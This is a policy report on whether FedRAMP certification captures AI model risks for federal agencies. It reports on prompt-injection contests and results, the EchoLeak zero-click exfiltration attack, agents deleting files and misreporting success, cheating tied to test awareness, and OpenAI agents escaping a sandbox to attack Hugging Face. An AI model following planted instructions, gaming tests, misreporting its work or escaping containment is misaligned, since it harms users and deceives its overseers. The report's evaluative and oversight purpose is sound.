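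FedRAMP has published one figure for the whole program, but it covers only whether providers respond to emergency messages. In a July 2026 test, 652 services responded and 10 did not, according to FedRAMP (2026). None of the 10 was a Class D service. This matters because a provider that ignores urgent warnings can't protect data for long. But a provider can respond promptly and still have poor encryption, so the 99 percent response rate can't replace the missing failure rate.

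### Assessors who work for the company they assess

The GCC High case also provides some of the best evidence on whether assessors are independent. An assessor that reports serious problems risks losing the client, because the provider can choose another firm next time. FedRAMP had recognized this risk and encouraged assessors to share privately any criticism they were unwilling to put in an official report.

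According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, two assessment firms told FedRAMP in 2020 that getting enough information from Microsoft to assess GCC High properly was "difficult to impossible". The firms were Coalfire, the product's first assessor, and Kratos, which replaced it. Kratos still officially recommended the product. FedRAMP later put Kratos on a corrective action plan because it thought the firm should have pushed Microsoft harder.

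Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. It said Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams and its talks with FedRAMP were not a back channel. Coalfire asked for written questions and then declined to answer them. Microsoft said it knew of no back channel and saw no need for one. GSA argued that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards, and that an assessor with a problem to report should put it in a formal finding.

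GSA has a point, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and an assessor that loses FedRAMP's recognition loses its business. But the private warnings weaken its argument because, if the former reviewer is right, the firms told FedRAMP something that an agency would not have learned from the official report. Coalfire also assesses Google, and nothing suggests that it had similar trouble there, but an agency can't rule that out from a short public letter.

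According to FedRAMP, under the 2026 rules the assessor no longer gives an overall recommendation when FedRAMP makes the official assessment itself. The assessor therefore can't help a client simply by recommending it. Assessors also have to take part in FedRAMP's review and explain their concerns, which could bring into the open warnings they used to give privately. But the provider takes part in the same review, so an assessor afraid of losing a client may still hold back. When an agency sponsors the certification, the assessor usually still makes a full recommendation.

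Another change, which could have the opposite effect, allows assessors to give providers general advice during an assessment, though they can't promise that a particular design will pass. FedRAMP argues that collaboration does not weaken independence as long as assessors keep enough distance to challenge the provider's claims. The advice may well improve security, since an assessor who finds a weak filter can suggest a better one. But it also gives the assessor a stake in the result, because the same firm may be testing its own suggestion the next year.

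FedRAMP can still discipline assessors. It accepts attestations only from firms it recognizes, and a firm that loses recognition twice can't get it back (FedRAMP, 2026). But FedRAMP needs staff with enough time to notice weak assessments. ProPublica put its staff at roughly two dozen, or more than 25 certified services per employee. It put the annual budget at $10 million, the lowest in a decade. Former employees described the program as little more than a rubber stamp.

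Providers still choose and pay their assessors under the new rules. FedRAMP can instead assess a service itself, but it offers this only to services it has explicitly prioritized and describes it as "extremely rare".

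## What controlled tests show about the models themselves

Even a flawless FedRAMP assessment would not measure how often the benefits agency's model follows a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter. Researchers outside the program have measured this, along with how often models cheat on tasks and how easily people get their help with something dangerous. They ran most of their tests in simulated workplaces, not in a government cloud, so an agency has to interpret the results with care.

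### A public contest to break AI agents

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, offered $171,800 in prizes to people who could make AI agents break their own rules. An agent here is a model that can act through software tools. The sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

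In each of the contest's 44 scenarios, the agent had a job, simulated tools and a set of rules, and the attacker had a specific goal, such as extracting private information. One attacker got an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. A similar disclosure from the benefits agency's files would be close to the worst outcome for the agency. AI judges scored the attempts first, and government experts decided appeals.

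Attackers could type to the agent directly or plant instructions in material that it would read. Planting worked far better:

| Attacker's goal | Success by typing directly | Success by planting instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| All goals in the contest | 5.7% | 27.1% |

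These rates are per session. A session can include several attempts, which probably explains why the rates are higher than the 3.4 percent success rate across all attempts.

Zou and colleagues then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models. After a single try, models broke the rules in 20 to 60 percent of the scenarios, depending on the model. Within ten tries, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. Because the researchers picked attacks that already worked, these figures overstate what an ordinary stranger could do, but a serious attacker would also start from attacks that had worked before.

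The study included GPT-4o, which Microsoft had offered to agencies at High under its Azure Government authorization since 2024. It also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and AWS announced High approval for one version of that model about seven weeks after the contest ended.

Zou and colleagues also found little evidence that more capable models are more robust. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times larger than GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but it was not proportionally more resistant to attack. An agency therefore can't assume that a provider's newest model is the safest one for processing claimants' letters.

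### The 2026 contest and its successors

A year later, a second contest made the attacker's job harder. The attacker had to plant an instruction that made the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, hide this from its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary, and gives no hint that anything is wrong, so the user has no reason to look further.

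The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2 percent. Attempts succeeded most often against agents that worked through tools such as email or health records, at 4.8 percent. The rate was 3.1 percent for agents that operated a computer by mouse and keyboard, and 2.5 percent for agents that wrote code.

The fall from 27 percent in 2025 to about 3 percent can't all be credited to progress, because the second contest had a harder goal, used different models, and counted attempts instead of sessions. The attackers also had an unrealistic advantage, since they could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. They didn't study attackers who adapt over several turns.

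The authors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but not from Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. That deserves some suspicion, but participants saw only random names for the models, so they could not have deliberately targeted Google's. Amazon also helped design the scenarios, and its Nova models were among the easier ones to attack.

Some of the tested models are in authorized services. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 1.0 percent, is in Kiro, a coding tool for which AWS announced a High authorization in June 2026. GPT-5.1 is in Azure Government. Dziemian and colleagues place the GPT and Claude families among the more robust models, though GPT-5.1 joined the contest late and faced fewer attempts.

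Models still differed widely in more recent tests. In a November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests. AWS's June approvals included GPT-5.4 and several Nemotron models, but not these two.

Developers also publish their own figures. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 97.13 percent of indirect ones, in which the instruction comes through outside material, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). It therefore failed about once in 10,000 direct attacks and once in 35 indirect ones. GPT-6 Sol is a later model than those in Microsoft's spring catalog or AWS's June approvals. Still, the pattern matches the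 2025 contest and suggests that the benefits agency should worry more about the letters it receives than about what its examiners type.

### Two models under one authorization

Suppose the benefits agency builds its claims application on Google's former Vertex AI platform, which has a High authorization, and has to choose between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. It would first have to confirm that Google offers both in a setup suitable for High. The 2026 contest gives it these scores:

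| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization of the platform | High | High |
| Attempts in the contest | About 19,600 | About 12,000 |
| Successful attempts | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Success against agents using tools | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| Success against agents operating a computer | 16.2% | 1.1% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 |
| Success when researchers replayed attacks that had worked on some model | 45% | 2.5% |

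Attackers succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against the other model. Both models have the same platform authorization, so an official who knew only that authorization could not have told which model was more vulnerable.

The gap matters more when an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

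chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of ten hostile letters succeeds would be 59 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5. With a hundred letters, success against Gemini would be nearly certain, and the chance against Claude would be 39 percent. This calculation is too simple, because attempts are not really independent and some uses are much safer than others. Nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios. But successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate against every model as the attempts continued.

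The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the organizers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with step-by-step reasoning on and Claude Opus 4.5 with it off, and participants could focus their effort wherever they liked. It also covers only robustness, so the model that better resists hidden instructions could still be worse at reading medical files.

Both models are now old. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the same attacks against Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, 16 percent worked, compared with 45 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agency that moved from the older model to the newer one would have cut the attack success rate by almost two-thirds without any change in the platform's authorization.

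### Requests for dangerous help

Gray Swan also tests misuse safeguards by measuring how often a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. The success rates for GPT-6.2 Astra are 1.4 percent for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological weapons, compared with 5.7 and 6.2 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan's reports on both models date from mid-November 2026, later than the provider lists that agencies could consult in September.

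Safeguards of this kind have improved. The UK government reported that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, and several hours for a later generation of models. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

The benefits agency has a more ordinary problem, an employee who wants convincing fake letters to send to claimants. Weapons tests poorly predict whether a model would help, because developers have strong reasons to concentrate their defenses on weapons, and a request for a polite letter about updating bank details looks like normal office work. A useful test would measure how often the model writes fraudulent letters and how often it refuses legitimate requests.

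### Cheating at ordinary tasks

Alignment researchers usually call this kind of cheating reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to look successful without doing what its user wanted. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

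The models' results vary widely. The figures below come from Gray Swan and from a Ukrainian news report on its results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
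| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Of these, Claude Opus 5.5 has the clearest link to a High authorization, because Google's guidance for Gemini for Government lists it as a built-in model. AWS offers models closely related to two others, Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6, in GovCloud, but did not announce High approval for those related models when it launched them.

The small differences in the table are less reliable than the large ones. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so one scenario can move it by up to four percentage points. A model that cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the rest would score 0.8 percent. A single scenario could therefore account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models, but not for the gap between any of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

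This kind of test is the most relevant to the agency that counts closed claims, because an AI agent that closes files without reading them would be cheating in the same way. Cheating may also be a symptom of a wider problem. InternetUA reports that in an Anthropic study from August, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

Providers already make claims about this behavior when they sell to government. When AWS (2026) brought Fable 5.1 to GovCloud in September, it wrote that a model that gets stuck "says so instead of reporting success" and is less likely to take shortcuts. An agency could check this alignment claim with a test like Gray Swan's.

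The results were less favorable when AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). This is consistent with the low rates in the table, because a model that cheats in 0.8 percent of runs still counts as one that cheats, and cybersecurity tasks may offer more opportunities to cheat.

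Studies of real use avoid some of the artificiality of tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 working sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in around 2 percent of them and severe attempts to evade monitoring about as often. One agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. The sessions suggest that cheating also happens outside the laboratory, but they came from a public dataset and from the traffic of Zhang's organization, Transluce, so they are weak evidence of how models would behave in a claims office.

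### From the test to a government deployment

An agency rarely uses a model in the form that the testers used. When UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for unauthorized attacks, it switched off the model's cybersecurity filters to see what the model would attempt if nothing blocked it (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). A deployment with those filters on should do better. Test results can also be too favorable. Azure Government has fewer abuse monitoring features than Microsoft's commercial cloud, so a score that depended on the missing features would be too high for a model hosted there.

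Settings matter too. The organizers of the 2026 contest turned reasoning off for most models. That matches the default for GPT-5.1 in Azure, but an agency that turns reasoning on is using a configuration the contest didn't test. In the one direct comparison, on the Chinese model Kimi K2, 30 percent of the replayed attacks worked with reasoning on and 35 percent with it off.

The largest difference is often in the agency's own application. A model that can't send email can't forward a claimant's file by email, however susceptible it is to malicious instructions. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such defenses, which limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from influencing its decisions. The test scores estimate how often a model would follow malicious instructions, and the access controls in the High baseline affect how much damage follows, so an agency needs to know about both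 to estimate its risk.

### Models that notice the test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic measures this by examining the model's internal activity as well as its words. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from its behavioral audit. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5, the model in Google's table, was 36 percent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites both figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

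That missing estimate matters a great deal, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 4 percent of test runs, and awareness of the test makes it behave perfectly in 36 percent of them. All the misbehavior then comes from the other 64 percent of runs:

rate when unaware = measured rate ÷ share of unaware runs = 4% ÷ 0.64 = 6.25%

If real work never looks like a test, the agency should expect a rate of about 6 percent instead of 4, which would be a tolerable measurement error. But if awareness of being tested shaped 90 percent of the runs, the same 4 percent would imply a rate of 40 percent in real use. The calculation also assumes that the runs are otherwise alike, which nobody can be sure of.

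*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real. Awareness could make a model look worse than it is, because it might do things in a simulation that it would never do to real people, but the paper gives reasons to doubt this explanation. In simulated cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

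### Can behavior be measured well enough to certify?

A behavioral score is much less stable than a finding that a service encrypts its stored files, which should still hold next week if nobody changes the settings. The score can also be badly misleading, as in an episode from August 2026. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test whether its coding tool, Claude Code, would follow planted instructions while running in a mode with automatic safety checks. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00 percent. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a security researcher, Johann Rehberger, then designed a new attack that worked roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time on a small sample.

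The firm's number may have been accurate. As a rule of thumb, if n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For 720 runs, that limit is 0.4 percent. If the ten runs of each scenario were nearly identical, the number of independent trials is closer to 72, and the limit rises to about 4 percent. Either way, the limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Rehberger's attack was of a different kind, so more repetitions of the tested attacks would not have predicted it.

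This makes a pass/fail certificate for robustness hard to defend today. Attackers look for whatever the test left out, and the test becomes outdated as they learn. FedRAMP dropped public benchmarks in 2024 partly because they would soon be out of date. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but that also makes its testing harder for anyone else to check.

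There is still a good case for measuring the models despite these failures. The ranking of the models in the 2026 contest stayed largely stable throughout, and most of it held up when the researchers replayed the attacks. A 17-fold difference is useful to a buyer even if neither number is exact. The government could require a dated score, listed with the model version, settings and tests, and reject models that fail against well-known attacks. It would have to repeat the tests often. Microsoft plans to retire GPT-5.1 from Azure Government in May 2027, eighteen months after the date of that version, so a certificate that took a year to produce would cover only the end of the model's working life.

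Alignment is harder to certify than robustness because what matters most is how a model behaves when it detects no oversight. Monitoring models during use could fill part of this gap, usually by having a second model review the first one's actions and reasoning. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. It also states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

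The benefits agency can still run a useful test in a few days. It could plant instructions in 300 old letters, varied enough to count as separate trials, and run the letters through its own application with its own filters. If the model followed none of the instructions, the agency could be fairly confident that attacks of that kind would work less than 1 percent of the time. That result would apply only until the provider changed the model.

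## Incidents involving authorized services and their models

Hidden instructions and cheating have also caused problems outside contests and tests. In 2025, researchers found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak an organization's files. A year later, Copilot summarized emails that customers had barred it from using. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The cases differ in how closely they relate to an authorized government service and in whether the model or the software around it was at fault.

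### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security discovered a flaw in Copilot that it later named EchoLeak. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim doesn't have to click on anything. To exploit it, a stranger could send an examiner at the benefits agency an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. Copilot would read the email along with the rest of the examiner's mail, follow the instructions, find a claimant's file and send part of it to the stranger. It would also hide where the instructions came from, so the examiner would have trouble working out what happened.

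The model contributed to the problem because it could not reliably distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that agents have a basic design flaw because they handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

The software around the model failed too. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack got past a prompt injection filter and a safeguard that removes links, then sent the data out through a Microsoft domain that Copilot's security settings allowed. The High baseline's controls on information flow and data exfiltration apply to these failures. A stricter limit on outgoing data could have stopped the leak even if the model had followed the email's instructions.

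Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found related problems in May, and finished the repair before Aim published its findings in June. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a repair, and attributed it partly to the time it took to find and educate the right teams at Microsoft. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers, and the case study also reports no known use by attackers.

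Some government customers already had Copilot by then. Microsoft released it in its Government Community Cloud (GCC), which is separate from GCC High, on December 13, 2024 (Narloch, 2024, *Microsoft 365 Copilot GCC generally available starting December 13th*). Web search was off by default there to keep sensitive information inside the government environment. That setting would probably not have stopped EchoLeak, which got data out through one of Microsoft's own services.

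Copilot did not yet have a High authorization when the flaw was repaired. Three months later, in September 2025, Microsoft's *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* (2025) still listed FedRAMP High for Copilot as "expected soon". It is unclear whether the GCC version had the flaw. Microsoft's statement about customers presumably covers agencies, but it means only that nobody used the flaw against them.

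A High authorization might not have helped much anyway. Gruss's team spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked, which is probably far longer than an assessor could spend on one feature of a large service.

### Protected emails that Copilot read anyway

The next incident involved no attacker. Organizations can label an email confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from using labeled messages. On January 21, 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was using labeled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such policies. Microsoft blamed a "code issue", according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

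Suppose an examiner writes a confidential email about suspected fraud in a claim and later asks Copilot to summarize everything about that claim. The policy should keep the email out of the summary. Under the fault, the summary could mention the fraud investigation, and an examiner in a hurry might paste that text into a letter to the claimant.

The fault was in the infrastructure. The service failed to withhold text from the model, and the model summarized it like any other text. A more accurate or better aligned model would have done the same.

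FedRAMP assessors are supposed to check whether a service enforces its access rules, and this rule looks easy to test. Office 365 for IT Pros tested it by sending a labeled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about the project. Microsoft had already installed the fix, so Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. The site questioned how Microsoft tests its software, since confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items.

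The damage may have been small. According to the Microsoft statement in Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails*, the exposed messages were ones that users had written themselves and kept in their own folders, so most people probably saw only text they already knew. Microsoft did not disclose how many organizations the fault affected, and TechInformed reported that public copies of its notices omit the date the fault first appeared.

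By this time Copilot was available in GCC High, which has a High authorization. Jones (2025) announced the release in *Microsoft 365 Copilot is now available in GCC-High* on December 1, 2025, seven weeks before the first reports of the fault, and described Copilot there as "adhering to FedRAMP High", which is vaguer than saying that GCC High's authorization covers Copilot.

It is also unclear whether the fault reached either government cloud. Microsoft told at least one commercial customer in a notice that the fault affected them, so an agency that used Copilot in early 2026 could search its notices for CW1226324, Microsoft's number for the fault.

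### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran the test without the filters that normally block such work, so that it could measure the models' full ability (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI tried to isolate the test from the internet, but AI agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets.

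The agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, and on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most advanced of the GPT-5.6 models. Agents using the research model did most of the damage. Agents using Sol ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied a small amount of private data, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

OpenAI said the models were trying to steal the solutions to their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the AI research organizations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could cheat. On either account the models were cheating, which is a failure of alignment. The infrastructure also failed, since the test environment did not contain them.

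#### OpenAI's account and its critics

OpenAI argues that the test conditions were very different from those in its products. It reported no effect on customers' data or on the operation of its services. In preliminary experiments after the intrusion, models given the standard instructions and supporting software from its products attacked systems outside their task less than a hundredth as often. OpenAI also offers customers an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself, and confirming them was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

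Critics were more concerned with how the company handles security. Kelley reported that on July 23, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, told companies that approach security this way, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace." The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI took a week or more to realize its models were behind the attack. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

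OpenAI's report gives these critics more support. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Staff traced it to the test but advised that there was no need to stop. On July 5, they found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal system, and OpenAI shut that system down. It resumed the tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

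According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation while arguing that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

#### GPT-5.6 and the edge of the authorization

Kelley's article placed the release of GPT-5.6 to agencies weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, but an OpenAI spokesperson gave an earlier date. OpenAI released the models to the public on July 9 and to federal customers on July 10, one day before the break-in and ten days before OpenAI linked its own models to the break-in. The Department of Health and Human Services received the models in late July, when the break-in was probably already public.

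Federal customers used GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which has a Moderate authorization rather than a High one. That authorization also covers OpenAI's developer platform, but the research network where the test ran was not part of either product. The intrusion is therefore not evidence that a control in the certified product failed. An assessor could have found every control in ChatGPT Enterprise working and had no reason to look at the research network.

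The two environments are harder to separate if they share staff. FedRAMP counts a service's policies, procedures and employees among its information resources, along with its hardware and software. If the people who let the test continue in June also handle alerts about ChatGPT Enterprise, their judgment matters for the certified service. An assessor could reasonably ask OpenAI whether the same people do both, and what has changed since June.

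An agency can also learn about the model from an incident outside the boundary. If the benefits agency gave Sol software tools and a backlog of claims, it would want to know that Sol had attacked another company's systems in a test. Sol had fewer safeguards in that test than it has in ChatGPT Enterprise, so the test is a poor guide to how often it would misbehave there.

### Which cases a provider would have to report

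FedRAMP released a new reporting rule in June 2026, after both Copilot cases and shortly before the Hugging Face intrusion. Providers already certified can keep following the older rule until 2027. The older rule, which FedRAMP's *RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* quotes, required providers to report any suspected or confirmed incident that caused an "actual or potential loss" of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under the new rule, an incident must affect, or be likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. A merely potential loss no longer counts, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains.

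The table shows the most natural reading of both rules. Its reading for Copilot is based on the assumption that the flaw was present in an authorized service that held an agency's data.

| Case | Reportable under the older rule? | Reportable under the 2026 rules? |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, with no known attack | Arguably | No |
| EchoLeak, if an attacker had taken an agency's files | Yes | Yes |
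| Copilot's use of protected emails | Arguably | Probably not |
| The Hugging Face intrusion, for OpenAI | No | No |

A flaw that nobody has exploited is normally a vulnerability rather than an incident. FedRAMP's category of internet-reachable vulnerabilities includes flaws in machines that have no direct connection to the internet but still act on material from it. EchoLeak would fit this category because it involves a model reading a stranger's email. The provider would have to deal with the flaw under the vulnerability rules but would not have to send agencies an incident report.

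FedRAMP had good reason to narrow the rule. It considered the old one too broad and unclear, and providers often did not follow it. Reports of every potential loss could also make the serious ones harder to notice. The disadvantage is that an agency might keep using Copilot for five months without receiving an incident report about a flaw like EchoLeak, when a report would have let it switch off the assistant's access to outside email.

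The email fault is harder to classify. It violated a security policy, so it was an incident under the federal definition. But if people saw only messages they had written, there was no unauthorized disclosure. A stricter reader could object that the agency had barred the service from processing those messages, so processing them compromised their confidentiality. If an examiner then pasted the fraud investigation into a letter to the claimant, the claimant would certainly learn something confidential, but Microsoft would probably never know.

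The classification greatly affects how quickly agencies hear about a problem. For a reportable incident, the new rule requires a Class D provider to send an initial report within an hour of its evaluation and an update at least every 24 hours after that. Microsoft issued its service alert about the email fault on February 3, thirteen days after the first customer reports. It posted an update on February 10 and scheduled the next for February 24. According to The Stack, the alert went largely unnoticed until the press reported it.

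OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion under either rule if, as it says, the intrusion affected neither its customers' data nor its services. Agencies already using GPT-5.6 would therefore have had to rely on OpenAI's public announcement of July 21. Hugging Face would have had to report the intrusion only if the agents had reached an agency's data in a FedRAMP-certified service.

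### Why the number of incidents is unknown

These cases are good evidence that such failures happen in real products and company networks, but not of how often they happen. Copilot had 15 million paid seats in early 2026, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. Two publicized faults among that many users don't show that problems are rare, because to calculate a rate, an agency would need to know how many hostile emails Copilot had read and how often it had obeyed them.

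The cases also became public partly by luck. Aim spent months looking for EchoLeak and had a commercial interest in publishing it. Customers happened to notice the email fault. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its models were involved. A successful attack like EchoLeak would have been much harder to notice, because the victim does nothing unusual and Copilot hides where its instructions came from.

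After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched its records for similar behavior and found a few other tests in which models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on outside services. Without the larger incident, OpenAI might never have looked. The search covered only OpenAI's records, and agencies have no comparable review of the models they use through Azure, Bedrock or Google.

FedRAMP's records are also incomplete. In RFC-0031, FedRAMP wrote that most certified providers "rarely notify FedRAMP of an incident", so a service with no reported incidents may still have had some.

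Incident reporting may improve under the 2026 rules. FedRAMP now has to review how providers handle incidents, based partly on a lack of reports. If a provider doesn't know the rules or has failed to follow them, FedRAMP will ask for a corrective plan and allow three months to carry it out, after which the provider may lose its certification.

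## How the government checks model behavior outside FedRAMP

Federal policy makes the agency that uses a model mainly responsible for checking its behavior. The agency has to test AI before relying on it for important decisions, and two central offices, at GSA and NIST, also test some models. Outsiders can learn about these duties much more easily than about the test results. In the best-documented case, government testers reported serious safety problems in a model that agencies could already buy.

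### What agencies have to test

The main duty to check model behavior comes from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used to decide claims for benefits is high-impact, so the benefits agency would need a good reason to treat its claims application otherwise.

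Before using the application, the agency has to test it and complete an impact assessment. The agency can't inspect a hosted model, so OMB lets it instead query the service and study the outputs, or give the vendor test cases and get back the results. The benefits agency could run 300 closed claims through the application and compare the model's dates with the ones its examiners established. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the application then reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After launch, the agency has to keep monitoring the application, train the staff who use it, and offer claimants a human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

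OMB sets no minimum score. It wants the agency to compare the AI with the existing process, which is sensible because people make mistakes too. Suppose examiners get the date wrong in 3 percent of files and the model in 2 percent. The agency could reasonably go ahead, but it would still want to know whether the model's mistakes were worse, for example because they always cost the claimant money.

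OMB's definition of risk in this memo covers much of what FedRAMP leaves out. It includes inaccurate or unreliable outputs, outputs that make it easier for people to do harm, and manipulation by an adversary. It excludes risks to the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data that goes into a model. A footnote adds that accepting the risk of an AI use is "separate from, and does not supersede" the authorization of an information system. The benefits agency therefore makes two decisions, an ATO for the system and a risk acceptance for the AI. The FedRAMP package helps a great deal with the ATO but offers little to the official deciding whether the model reads medical files well enough.

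The agency must also explain in the impact assessment how it will reassess the AI after a "significant modification", an update that changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier tests misleading. A new model that handled unclear medical files differently would surely qualify. Yet FedRAMP's change rules let a provider announce a new model after launching it, so the agency could be required to reassess the AI before it knows the model has changed.

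### Where the duty stops

Agencies can avoid M-25-21's requirements in several ways. For example, an agency can argue that the model's summary is not a principal basis for the decision because an examiner also reads the file. This argument is fair if examiners do read the file, but much weaker if their caseload leaves them little time to do so. The agency must put such a determination in writing and publish a summary of it.

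A chief AI officer, the senior official responsible for an agency's use of AI, can also waive a requirement. The officer has to find that meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations, then tell OMB within 30 days and renew the finding every year. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. The memo does not apply to national security systems.

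The largest gap is probably in ordinary office work. An employee who uses a hosted model to edit emails is not making a high-impact decision, so M-25-21 doesn't require the agency to test the model for that use. But the model may have access to the employee's mailbox, and an instruction hidden in an email can do as much damage as one hidden in a claims application. OMB tells agencies to set a generative AI policy with adequate safeguards but leaves the details to them.

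### What agencies can demand when they buy

A companion memo, M-25-22, covers AI purchases and has applied to new solicitations since about October 2025. It advises that vendors update their disclosures when they add AI features to a product an agency already uses. OMB repeated that advice for language models in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04.

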